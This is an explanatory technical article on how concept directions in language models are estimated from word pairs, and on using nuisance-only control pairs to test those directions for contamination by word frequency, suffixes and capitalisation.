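# Nuisance-only control pairs: testing concept directions in language models for contamination

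## Concept directions from word pairs, and how other differences enter them

A concept direction is a vector that represents one concept, such as gender, tense or language, in the space of a language model's word representations. Researchers usually estimate it from word pairs. For gender, they subtract the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen", do the same for "man" and "woman" and other similar pairs, and average the results. Differences specific to one pair should mostly cancel, leaving gender. Researchers can then use the direction to detect the concept in a model's internal state or to push the model's output towards it.

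Averaging keeps every difference the pairs share, and pairs chosen for gender may also share a difference in word frequency or word form. Nuisance-only control pairs are a check for this. The two words in such a pair share the concept but differ in the suspected unwanted attribute. For example, "boy" and "lad" have the same gender, but "boy" is much more common. If the differences within such pairs lie partly along the supposed gender direction, part of that direction reflects frequency. No single paper seems to describe the whole check under this name. Its parts come from statistics and from work on word embeddings, language models' output layers, and steering.

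### Unembedding vectors and counterfactual pairs

A language model converts the text so far, the context $x$, into a vector $\lambda(x)$. For each token $y$ in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) it also stores a fixed vector $\gamma(y)$, the unembedding vector. The model that Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used for their experiments, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, has 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of $\lambda(x)$ with every unembedding vector and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

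$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y'))}$$

For two words $y_0$ and $y_1$ in the same context the denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top \big(\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0)\big).$$

The difference between two unembedding vectors determines how the odds between the two words change from one context to another, which is the reason for working with differences.

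Before large language models existed, researchers had noticed that such differences line up across pairs. In word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector learned from the words that appear near it, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used this in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* to find a gender direction from pairs such as she/he and mother/father, whose definitions they say differ "mainly" in gender.

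Park and colleagues use a strict definition, in which a concept is any factor of variation that one can change in isolation. They treat a binary concept as a variable $W$ with an order, for instance male⇒female, so that the sign of a direction has a meaning. A counterfactual pair consists of two outputs, $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$, that differ only in the value of $W$. A vector $\bar\gamma_W$ represents the concept if, for essentially every counterfactual pair, $\gamma(Y(1)) - \gamma(Y(0))$ equals $\bar\gamma_W$ times some positive number. These differences may vary in length, but essentially all of them must point the same way.

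Real vectors satisfy this only approximately, so Park and colleagues estimate the direction by a mean over the $n_W$ available pairs,

$$\tilde\gamma_W = \frac{1}{n_W}\sum_{i=1}^{n_W}\big[\gamma(y_i(1)) - \gamma(y_i(0))\big],$$

which they then rescale to length one. The lists behind their 27 concepts are short. The longest has 63 pairs (noun⇒plural, as in album/albums), the shortest has four, and male⇒female rests on 11.

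Two concepts $W$ and $Z$ are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. English⇒French and male⇒female are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, since no word can be French and Russian at once. Gender and word frequency seem separable, because "boy", "girl", "lad" and "lass" cover all four combinations, if one ignores that "lad" and "lass" are also regional.

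### The causal inner product

Rescaling a vector to length one requires a notion of length, and comparing two directions requires a notion of angle, but training determines neither. Park and colleagues show this by replacing every $\gamma(y)$ with $A\gamma(y) + \beta$ and every $\lambda(x)$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix and $\beta$ any constant vector. The softmax probabilities don't change, because $A$ cancels in the dot product and $\beta$ adds the same amount to every word's score. The angles between unembedding vectors, however, can change a great deal. Whether the gender direction is at right angles to the French direction therefore depends on the choice of inner product.

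Their choice is what they call a causal inner product: one under which the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal. To compute one they need a further assumption, that for a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us little about its value on a causally separable one. The draw is from the word list, and they are explicit that the assumption could fail for words drawn from running text. Given enough separable concepts to span the space, the assumption ties the inner product to the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, apart from $d$ free positive numbers, one per dimension. They have no principle for picking those numbers. Setting them all to one gives the working formula

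$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v.$$

An equivalent recipe is to multiply the unembedding vectors by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}$, a step known as whitening, and then use the ordinary dot product.

It is debatable how well the word "causal" fits the formula. In Park and colleagues' heatmap, most pairs of concepts are nearly orthogonal, as the definition requires. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite later work in which whitening made even random vectors nearly orthogonal, without any causal separability. They add that the theory covers only a model's last layer, so it doesn't support conclusions about directions in the middle layers, where much steering is done.

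*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that a difference of means requires no inner product, while cosines and lengths do. Any unwanted component that the pairs share is therefore in $\tilde\gamma_W$ whichever inner product one chooses, though the choice affects its reported size.

### What a pair difference contains

Call the concept that the direction should represent the target concept, $W$, and call anything else that differs between the two words of a pair a nuisance attribute, $Z$. Let $w$ be the true direction of the target and $z_1, z_2, \dots$ the directions of the nuisance attributes. If concepts add up linearly, the difference for pair $i$ is

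$$d_i = a_i\,w + \sum_k b_{ik}\,z_k + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $a_i$ is how far the pair moves along the target, $b_{ik}$ how far it moves along nuisance attribute $k$, and $\varepsilon_i$ whatever is peculiar to those two words.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum over changed concepts for pairs of texts. One example pairs a description of a pretty pink round matte frame with one of an ugly grey round metallic frame. The judgement of looks, the colour and the texture each contribute a term to the difference because they change, while the shape and the object stay the same and contribute none.

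Averaging over $n$ pairs gives

$$\bar d = \bar a\,w + \sum_k \bar b_k\,z_k + \bar\varepsilon.$$

The last term shrinks as pairs are added. If the peculiarities of different pairs are independent and centred on zero, averaging over $n$ pairs reduces their standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt n$, which is about 3.3 for 11 pairs and 7.9 for 63. A nuisance term also averages out if its differences balance across pairs. For example, if the female word is rarer in half the pairs and more common in the other half, by similar amounts, $\bar b_k$ for frequency is close to zero. If the female word is usually the rarer one, $\bar b_k$ settles at the average frequency gap and stays there however many pairs are added. The sum of these remaining terms is the contamination of the estimated direction.

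A small example with invented numbers makes the sizes concrete. Take two coordinates, orthonormal under the causal inner product. The first is the target, say male⇒female, and the second is frequency, running from common to rare. Four pairs have differences (1, 0.9), (1, 0.1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0.3). All four move one unit along gender, and all four move some way towards rarer words. Their mean is (1, 0.5). Its length is $\sqrt{1 + 0.25} = 1.118$, so the estimated direction of length one is

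$$(0.894,\ 0.447).$$

The estimated gender direction has a cosine of 0.447 with the frequency axis, so frequency accounts for a fifth of its squared length. The estimate is about 27 degrees from the true gender axis, even though the true gender and frequency directions are exactly orthogonal here.

If each pair's difference also has noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, averaging 11 such pairs leaves noise of about 0.30 in each coordinate of the mean, and averaging 110 leaves about 0.10. The frequency coordinate stays near 0.5, so a longer list of the same kind of pair only brings the estimate closer to the tilted direction.

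Pairs in real lists are likely to share differences other than the intended concept. English often marks the female word with a suffix. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "actor" is treated as the default form and "actress" as the marked one, and Park and colleagues give this pair as their example for male⇒female. Waiter/waitress and host/hostess also have the suffix on the female side, so the word-form terms of such pairs add up instead of cancelling. Word frequency also affects pair differences. When Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, doubled the sentences containing "boy" in a training corpus and retrained the embeddings, the length of the boy/girl difference changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man/woman.

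Tokenisation also affects which word pairs can be used and what their vectors represent. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector of its own and Park and colleagues had to leave it out. Common words are the most likely to have their own token, so this rule probably favours pairs in which both words are common. That may even reduce frequency differences within pairs, though it shortens the list. It is harder to avoid tokens that are also fragments of other words. The French word "est" is also a piece of "estuary" and "estrange", so its vector mixes several uses. Park and colleagues concede that this adds a lot of noise to their results, but some of the distortion may be systematic. If it is mainly the French words in English/French pairs that double as fragments of English ones, the distortion falls consistently on one side of the pairs and averaging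 will keep part of it.

The same thing happens outside word pairs. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction built from prompts that paired a young woman with an old man. Moving an image along that direction changed the person's sex as well as their age. Averaging over more such prompts could not have separated the two. Joshi and colleagues note more generally, in setting up their identifiability proof, that two concepts cannot be distinguished using pairs in which they always change together.

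### Do pairs keep off-target concepts out?

Park and colleagues argue that a direction built from word pairs would carry no information about correlated off-target concepts, which seems to conflict with all this. In this sense, they suggest, one might view it as an ideal probe. A linear probe, a common alternative to word pairs, is a classifier trained on the model's context vectors to predict a concept, and it can absorb correlations in its training text. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could come to use maleness as evidence.

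The argument rests on their theorem connecting the direction to the model's predictions. For any counterfactual pair and any context vector $\lambda$, the log-odds of $Y(1)$ against $Y(0)$ equal $\alpha\,\lambda^\top \bar\gamma_W$, where $\alpha$ is a positive number that depends on the pair. The proof takes two lines. The first is the softmax cancellation shown earlier, which holds for any two words. The second replaces $\gamma(Y(1)) - \gamma(Y(0))$ with $\alpha\bar\gamma_W$, which follows from the definition of a counterfactual pair.

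In the running example, the average pair difference is $w + 0.5z$, so the same two lines give log-odds of $\lambda^\top w + 0.5\,\lambda^\top z$. If a context is neutral on gender ($\lambda^\top w = 0$) but favours rare words ($\lambda^\top z = 1$), the log-odds are 0.5, or odds of about 1.65 to 1 for the female word. This is a correct prediction about the two words, because the female word is the rarer one, but it is a wrong reading of gender. A gender probe that uses the estimated direction will make this error in every such context.

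So the claim holds for true counterfactual pairs, and using them protects against confounding from correlations in a labelled corpus. The list of pairs can also be confounded, and this is if anything harder to notice, because the list looks cleaner than a corpus.

True counterfactual pairs are probably rare. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, prove their results in a model where, for any concept, one can find pairs of tokens that differ in that concept alone. They say they make the underlying assumption for simplicity. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, criticize this assumption, arguing that a pair of single tokens is ambiguous. For example, king/queen could represent male⇒female, words starting with k versus words starting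 with q, or neighbouring ranks in a pack of cards.

Unrelated differences are a bigger problem for a direction taken from a single word pair than for one averaged over a list. King and queen are also playing cards and begin with k and q, but neither is true of man and woman, so those differences mostly vanish in the mean. The differences that matter are the ones many pairs on the list share, like the suffix in actor/actress and waiter/waitress.

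Nguyen and Leng's remedy is to replace word pairs with contrasting prompts and take differences between the model's activations on them. This extends the method to concepts like truthfulness, which no word pair captures, but it does not remove shared nuisances. According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), contrasting prompts often also differ in length, syntax, answer format and other respects, and the extracted direction may encode those differences. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) gives the same warning about topic, style and length, and adds that imbalances can remain even in deliberately balanced data.

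Park, Choe and Veitch have since become more guarded. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), they and a fourth author write of probes in general that it is unclear what makes an ideal one or how best to find it. They call freedom from off-target entanglement a stringent requirement that finite training data cannot guarantee. For directions built from word pairs, the practical difficulty is that the coordinates are unlabeled. In the running example, one can read the 0.447 off the second coordinate because the example was set up with a frequency axis. In a real model, the same direction is a list of 4,096 numbers, none of them marked "frequency", and finding the unwanted part takes a second set of word pairs whose differences are already known.

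## What counts as a nuisance-only control pair

Let $Y(w, z)$ be the word with value $w$ on the target concept and value $z$ on the nuisance attribute. A counterfactual pair for the target is $Y(0, z)$ and $Y(1, z)$. A nuisance-only control pair, or control pair for short, is $Y(w, 0)$ and $Y(w, 1)$. If the target is gender and the nuisance is word frequency, boy/girl is a counterfactual pair and boy/lad is a control pair.

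Whether a pair is a control therefore depends on the target concept. Album/albums is a counterfactual pair for estimating a plural direction, but a control pair for estimating a gender direction, because neither word refers to anything with a gender.

In the sum from the previous section, the difference for pair $j$ contains a target term $a_j\,w$ and nuisance terms $b_{jk}\,z_k$. A control pair has $a_j = 0$ and at least one nonzero $b_{jk}$. Ideally it has exactly one, but having $a_j = 0$ matters more. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that someone tests a perfect gender direction, (1, 0), with a supposed frequency pair whose difference is really (0.2, 1). The pair extends 0.2 along the direction, so the clean direction looks contaminated. If the words instead differ in frequency and length but not in gender, the pair won't extend along a perfect gender direction, because separable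 concepts are orthogonal under the causal inner product. Any contamination it reveals is real, though it could come from either attribute.

The pairs on a control list must also be ordered the same way, for instance with the common word first and the rare one second. Otherwise their differences cancel in the average. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, provide some indirect evidence. They built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, and tested whether the difference within one pair predicts the missing word of another pair with the same relation. Across the settings they tried for one type of embedding, the best accuracy was 71% for regular plurals and 19% for exact synonyms such as sofa/couch. There are probably several reasons for the gap, but one is that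 "synonym" does not specify which word comes first, so synonym pairs have no particular reason to share a difference.

### Three ways to keep the target fixed

For a gender direction, the two words in a control pair can both be male, both be female, or both be genderless. All three kinds of pair are possible for every nuisance attribute.

| Nuisance attribute | Both words male | Both words female | Gender does not apply |
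|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | boy / lad | girl / lass | murder / slaying |
| Number | king / kings | queen / queens | album / albums |
| Language | king / roi | queen / reine | house / maison |
| Capitalisation | king / King | queen / Queen | always / Always |

If concepts add up, the three columns should give the same result, because the step from common to rare is the same vector whatever the gender of the words. Park and colleagues' definition implies this for the male and female columns, since it requires all counterfactual pairs for frequency to point the same way. Real vectors might not fit this exactly, so it is worth building both columns and comparing them.

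Another reason to build both is that the target may shift slightly within a pair. Perhaps "lad" is a little more masculine in use than "boy", and "lass" a little more feminine than "girl". These errors have opposite signs on a male⇒female axis. If the boy/lad difference is (−0.2, 1) and the girl/lass difference is (0.2, 1), where the first coordinate is the target, their average is (0, 1). A control list made only of male words would keep the error.

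Pairs to which gender does not apply are the easiest to collect, and nothing in their definitions can drift towards male or female. But they are also the least like the words in the target list, so the frequency difference between two words for a killing, for example, may not resemble the one between two words for a child. Park and colleagues also assume that one can read the gender off each word, so that "king" means male, but "sofa" has no gender to read. Using sofa/couch as a control therefore requires the further assumption that two words with no gender do not differ along the gender direction.

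That assumption is plausible for furniture but less so for occupations. The words "programmer" and "homemaker", from the title of the paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, are gender-neutral by definition, but people don't use them equally often for men and women. A rare and a common name for the same job could also differ in how often people use them for each gender. Translations raise a similar problem, since French and Spanish nouns for objects have a grammatical gender. Pairing an adverb with its translation avoids this problem.

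Some pairs keep the target attribute fixed but are still poor controls because the nuisance attribute hardly changes. Lad/chap and lady/madam, both listed as exact synonyms in the Hugging Face copy of BATS, hold gender constant, but a corpus count is needed to check whether they differ much in frequency. A pair with no frequency gap can't reveal frequency contamination, however contaminated the direction is.

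### Random word pairs and random labels

Two other checks look similar to control pairs but test different things. Park and colleagues compare each target list with random word pairs. They estimate the concept direction with one pair left out, project that pair's difference onto it, and repeat this for every pair. They then project the differences between the words in 100,000 random pairs onto the direction. For 26 of their 27 concepts, all but thing⇒part (as in bus/seats), the counterfactual pairs extend much further along the direction than the random ones do.

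The leave-one-out check shows that the pairs on a list share some direction, but not that they share only the intended one. In the running example, each of the four pairs projects between 0.90 and 1.25 onto the direction estimated from the other three. Each would project exactly 1 onto the true gender axis. So a direction 27 degrees off that axis passes the check easily, and leaving a pair out doesn't reveal the error because the remaining pairs have the same frequency difference.

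Random word pairs can't reveal whether a gender direction is contaminated by word frequency. Both words come from the same random draw, so neither position is more likely to hold the rarer word, and the differences average zero along every direction, contaminated or not. Random pairs do show how far apart two arbitrary words typically lie along the direction, which gives a scale. Control pairs keep gender fixed and always put the rarer word in the same position, so their average projection can differ from zero.

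The other check, the control task, has a confusingly similar name. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested whether a probe finds linguistic structure in a model's vectors or just memorises words. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, drawn in roughly the proportions of the real tags, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can only learn such labels by memorising which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

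A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network could have achieved its accuracy largely by memorising.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret control accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that fixed random labels remove the ambiguity of real language and may leave a rather trivial task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probe used a random model's vectors, so it depends on the representations as well as on the probe.

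The more basic problem for contaminated directions is that frequency and word form are real properties of words. A probe that reads gender partly from frequency has not memorised anything, so it would do badly on random labels, which are unrelated to frequency, and would score as selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline and takes a high value to indicate that the representation encodes the target property. That inference is too strong when the training labels are confounded, because the representation may encode the confound.

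One could apply random labels to word pairs by shuffling which word of each pair comes first before averaging the differences. If the pairs differ in a consistent way, the shuffled mean would be much shorter than the real one. Pairs that differ consistently in frequency would pass this test as easily as pairs that differ consistently in gender.

The "nuisance leakage" check in *One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) is more similar to the control pair. It uses pairs of texts that differ "primarily" in one concept. Sood suggests measuring how much each pair also differs in length, sentiment, topic or similar properties, and checking whether those differences correlate with the pair's projection onto the concept direction. This requires no extra pairs. In the running example the correlation would be perfect, because pairs with larger frequency gaps project further.

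But this check works only if the frequency gap varies across pairs. If all four pairs had the difference (1, 0.5), their mean and the tilt of the direction would be unchanged, while every pair would have the same frequency gap and the same projection, so there would be nothing to correlate. The check therefore misses differences that all the pairs share equally, which contaminate the direction most consistently. Separate control pairs can detect them. They work like the negative controls used in epidemiology, which are comparisons in which the effect under study should be absent.

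### Park and colleagues' lists as a stock of controls

Many of the 27 lists that Park and colleagues used can serve as controls for a gender direction. The most useful are below, with the gender list for comparison.

| Concept | Pairs | Example | Origin of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| frequent⇒infrequent | 32 | bad / terrible | ChatGPT-4 |
| noun⇒plural | 63 | album / albums | BATS |
| verb⇒past form | 47 | accept / accepted | BATS |
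| verb⇒third person | 32 | accept / accepts | BATS |
| verb⇒-ing form | 31 | add / adding | BATS |
| lower⇒upper case | 34 | always / Always | ChatGPT-4 |
| English⇒French | 46 | April / avril | ChatGPT-4 |
| French⇒German | 35 | ami / Freund | ChatGPT-4 |
| male⇒female | 11 | actor / actress | BATS |

Eight of the 27 lists came from ChatGPT-4: frequency, capitalisation, the four language lists, small⇒big and pronoun⇒possessive. Country⇒capital came from a file in another research project, and the remaining 18 came from BATS. (The main text of the paper credits BATS with 22 concepts, which doesn't match the appendix.)

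There are more controls than targets here, so the estimate of the gender direction is likely to be noisier than the control estimate. All the words are single tokens in LLaMA-2, and anyone using another model has to filter the lists again.

How a word list was made affects how far you can trust it. For the inflections in BATS, Gladkova and colleagues excluded words that a standard dictionary database assigns to more than one part of speech, because a pair like walk/walks could be two verb forms or a singular and a plural noun. They were less strict with the semantic relations, including male/female, because removing every ambiguous word would have left mostly rare ones.

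ChatGPT-4 applied no such published rule, so its pairs need checking one by one. In April/avril, the example for English⇒French, capitalisation changes along with the language, because English capitalises the names of months and French doesn't. April is also a woman's name, which matters if the target is gender.

### Checking whether a control pair is pure

Discarding a control pair because it has a large projection onto the gender direction is circular. A large projection can mean that the pair changes gender or that the direction contains frequency, and the pair is meant to detect the second possibility. Discarding such pairs would make any direction appear uncontaminated.

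Evidence that both words in a pair have the same gender has to come from outside the model's vectors, for example from dictionaries or from people who rate each word. Evidence that the nuisance attribute differs must also come from outside, such as corpus counts for frequency or spelling for capitalisation. For other attributes that may change along with the intended nuisance, a second control list can help, because projecting onto the direction of another nuisance is not circular in the same way.

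The example pair for frequent⇒infrequent, bad/terrible, changes intensity as well as frequency, because "terrible" is a stronger word than "bad". This is a minor problem when testing a gender direction. Neither word has a gender, so the pair is still a control, but a researcher may attribute to frequency an effect that intensity caused. The problem is serious for a target like adjective⇒superlative, as in bad/worst, because a superlative is also a stronger form, so bad/terrible partly changes the target concept itself.

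Exact synonyms, such as murder/slaying, are purer controls than synonyms that differ in intensity, such as hungry/starving and dislike/hate. BATS lists the two kinds separately. Where exact synonyms are scarce, one can balance the list instead. The rarer word is presumably the stronger one in hungry/starving, but it is the weaker one in rain/drizzle. If the list includes both kinds of pair, each ordered from common to rare, the changes in intensity tend to cancel while the changes in frequency add up. To check the balance, one can ask people which word of each pair is stronger, without telling them which is more common.

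In **actor/actress**, the nuisance attribute is the suffix, which also marks gender. A pure control for "-ess" would need two words of the same gender, one with the suffix and one without. Nouns for men don't take the suffix, so one of the four combinations of gender and suffix is missing, and the suffix and the concept are not causally separable.

Partial controls can still narrow down what a direction responds to. Verb⇒noun pairs such as agree/agreement, of which Park and colleagues have 11, test whether the gender direction responds to longer, derived words in general. Fort/fortress adds the letters "-ress" without referring to a woman, but one pair is too few to make a list. Neither control tests the feminine suffix itself.

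A better approach is to change the target list. One can estimate the direction from pairs with a suffix, such as lion/lioness, and again from pairs without one, such as nephew/niece and bull/cow, then compare the two estimates. Pairs like widow/widower, where the male word has the extra ending, can offset pairs like lion/lioness, but they are few, and a word like "widower" may not be a single token.

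Even if the two estimates differ, the suffix may not be the reason. "Actress" is also the marked form rather than the default, and may be the rarer word. Sprouse et al. (2021) study the related question of whether markedness or frequency better explains the gender asymmetries in pairs like actor/actress and prince/princess. The need for experiments suggests that markedness and frequency are closely linked, and a word list alone will not separate them.

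The example pair for French⇒German is ami/Freund. Both words mean a male friend, so the pair holds gender fixed, but it changes capitalisation as well as language because German capitalises all nouns. Park and colleagues found that their capitalisation direction has a non-trivial inner product with every language direction except French⇒Spanish, and suggest that the languages' different capitalisation rules may be the reason.

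Capitalisation and language can vary separately, so pure controls exist. The simplest are pairs of words that aren't nouns. Park and colleagues use one elsewhere in the same paper, déjà/bereits (both meaning "already"), in which neither word has a capital letter or a grammatical gender. Capitalising the French noun also works, giving Ami/Freund, provided that "Ami" is a single token. Projecting the noun pairs and the other pairs separately onto the capitalisation direction, which has 34 pairs of its own, would show how much the capitals contribute. If only the noun pairs have a component along that direction, dropping them from the language controls should solve the problem.

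## Projecting control pairs onto a concept direction

The test projects the difference between the two members of each control pair onto the estimated concept direction and averages the results. If a gender direction does not also encode frequency, pairs that differ only in frequency should average about zero.

1. Fix the inner product. For unembedding vectors, compute the covariance matrix over the whole vocabulary and use $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_C$ for every length and projection that follows.
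2. Orient the control pairs, for instance with the common word first. The order should come from corpus counts, before anyone looks at a projection.
3. Estimate the direction $\bar\gamma_W$ from the target pairs, rescale it to length one, and project each control difference $c_j$ onto it, which gives $p_j = \langle \bar\gamma_W, c_j\rangle_C$.
4. Project each target pair onto a direction estimated from the other target pairs only.
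5. Project the differences between many random pairs of words onto $\bar\gamma_W$.
6. Compare the three means, keeping the signs.

### Leave-one-out and shared words

Step 4 matters because the vectors are long and each list has few pairs. Under the causal inner product, two random words in LLaMA-2 typically lie about 90 apart ($\sqrt{2 \times 4096}$), and the average of 11 such differences has a length of about 27. Each of the 11 pairs then projects about 27 onto that average because the average includes it, even though the pairs have nothing in common. Leaving the pair out of the average brings its projection to around zero.

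A control pair may share a word with a target pair. King/kings contains "king", so it will project onto any direction that king/queen helped to define. With 11 pairs of otherwise unrelated words, one shared word shifts the projection by about 14. The shift is positive if the word comes first in both pairs, and negative if it comes first in one and second in the other. The simplest remedy is to drop king/queen from the target list before projecting king/kings. Adding queen/queens to the controls also helps. "Queen" comes second in its target pair and first in its control pair, so its shift is negative and roughly cancels the shift from "king".

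### What random pairs provide

For any direction $u$ of length one, the projections of single words have a variance of exactly one across the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\langle u, \gamma\rangle_C\big) = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} u = \langle u, u\rangle_C = 1.$$

The difference between two random words therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, or 1.41, along every concept direction, contaminated or not. (The invented numbers of the running example are on a different scale.) The mean of 32 random pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.25. A list of 32 frequency pairs that averages 2 along the gender direction would clearly stand out from random pairs, but one that averages 0.2 would not, so a small contamination can go unnoticed.

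The signs of the projections matter for the same reason. If the projections are roughly normal, their absolute values average about 1.1 for random pairs, even when the direction is clean. Signed projections average zero unless the pairs share a difference along the direction.

A second reference comes from shuffling which word comes first in each target pair, rebuilding the direction, and projecting the control pairs onto it, many times over. This shows how far the controls extend along directions built from the same words but without a consistent concept. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) takes this approach for directions estimated from prompts, permuting the labels while keeping the prompts, layer and estimator fixed. Only 3 of its 11 combinations of model and concept exceeded the shuffled-label baseline by two standard deviations, so this comparison can be much harder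 to pass than it sounds.

### The running example, per unit of frequency

In the running example, the estimated gender direction is (0.894, 0.447). Take a control pair with the difference (0, 2), which keeps gender fixed and moves two units towards rarer words. It projects

$$0 \times 0.894 + 2 \times 0.447 = 0.894.$$

A perfect target pair, (1, 0), also projects 0.894. Judged by its projection, a pair like boy/lad is as much a change of gender as an uncontaminated boy/girl would be. A typical pair from the actual target list, (1, 0.5), projects 1.118, of which frequency contributes 0.224. (With leave-one-out, the four target pairs average 1.09, slightly less than 1.118.)

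The 0.894 says little by itself, because it depends on how large a frequency gap the control pairs happen to have. A control pair with the difference (0, 0.5) projects only 0.224 onto the same direction. Dividing by the gap gives 0.447 in both cases, so researchers should report the result per unit of nuisance difference:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{mean projection of the control pairs}}{\text{mean nuisance gap of the control pairs}}.$$

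For word frequency, a convenient unit is a tenfold difference in corpus counts. For capitalisation, each pair simply counts as one unit.

Multiplying the slope by the mean gap of the target pairs, here 0.5, estimates how much the contamination adds to their projections. The result is 0.224, a fifth of the typical target pair's projection of 1.118. This assumes that the effect is proportional to the gap, which seems reasonable for log frequency but is worth checking with control pairs that have small and large gaps.

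Dividing each control projection by the length of the pair's difference, which gives a cosine, would also remove the dependence on the gap. In the example, the result is again 0.447. In a real model, most of that length is specific to the pair's two words, so the cosine can be small even when the projection is large. A random pair with a length of 90 and a projection of 9, more than six standard deviations from zero, has a cosine of only 0.1.

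### Evidence from LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues carried out steps 1, 4 and 5 on LLaMA-2 in the comparison with random pairs described in the previous section. Only thing⇒part, which has 13 pairs, failed that comparison, plausibly because the difference between a bus and its seats has little in common with the difference between another object and one of its parts. If the target pairs' projections are no larger than those of random pairs, there is no concept direction to test for contamination, so this comparison should come before any control pairs.

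They didn't project a list of control pairs, but one of their steering experiments amounts to projecting a single one. They add a multiple $\alpha$ of $\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ to the context vector and record how the odds between two words change. For "King" against "king", the change in the log-odds is

$$\alpha\,\bar\lambda_W^\top\big(\gamma(\text{King}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\,\langle \bar\gamma_W,\ \gamma(\text{King}) - \gamma(\text{king})\rangle_C,$$

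which is $\alpha$ times the projection of the control pair king/King onto the gender direction. Their plot shows the odds of "queen" over "king" rising while the odds of "King" over "king" stay flat, so this pair passes. But it is one pair, and it tests for capitalisation, which hardly ever differs between the two words of a gender pair. It has no bearing on frequency or suffixes.

Their heatmap covers many more attributes. It shows the absolute value of the causal inner product between the estimated directions of every two of their 27 concepts, 351 pairs in all. Most values are close to zero. The exceptions are two blocks along the diagonal, one for the ten verb concepts and one for the four language pairs, and the overlap between capitalisation and three of the language pairs described in the previous section.

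Each heatmap entry is the causal inner product of two concept directions, which equals the correlation between their scores across all tokens in the vocabulary. In the running example, the entry for gender and frequency would be 0.447, meaning that tokens that score as more female also tend to score as rarer. Park and colleagues offer plots of such scores as a separate sanity check. The plots show no correlation between gender and English⇒French and a clear one between two verb inflections. They could reveal a curved relationship, but their correlations are the same values as the heatmap entries.

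### Why the heatmap is not a contamination test

Near-zero entries are weak evidence of separation, because whitening makes most directions nearly orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the code from a later paper by Park's group on categories and hierarchies of concepts. The code reproduced that paper's finding that animal categories are orthogonal, but it gave the same result for five nonsense categories of random objects and for untrained unembedding vectors. Joy and sadness were also orthogonal, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. For random vectors in $n$ dimensions, the typical cosine is $1/\sqrt n$, about 0.016 for LLaMA-2. By Golechha and colleagues' reasoning, an entry would have to be clearly smaller than that to count as evidence of separation.

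This criticism doesn't apply to large entries, which still need an explanation, and a heatmap doesn't show where they come from. Some probably come from shared words. The verb "accept" is the first word in both accept/accepts and accept/accepted, so its vector enters both directions with a minus sign. If two lists share all their first words and are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between their directions is about one half. Park and colleagues attribute the blocks to similarity of meaning, but shared words may account for part of them.

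The language concepts seem to follow the same pattern. English⇒French has a high absolute causal inner product with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, but is nearly orthogonal to German⇒Spanish, which doesn't involve French. English⇒French ends at French, while French⇒German and French⇒Spanish start from it, so their signed products with English⇒French should be negative. The product of French⇒German and French⇒Spanish should be positive because both start from French. Taking absolute values hides this difference. For a gender direction, it would hide whether the direction points towards rare words or common ones, which is needed to compare the result with the word list.

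The inner product is also symmetric, while contamination need not be. The French⇒German direction includes capitalisation because pairs like ami/Freund change it, whereas the pairs in the capitalisation list, such as always/Always, don't change the language. The heatmap entry would be the same if the capitalisation list were the contaminated one. Projecting control pairs avoids much of this ambiguity because the researcher has checked, without relying on the model, what each pair holds fixed.

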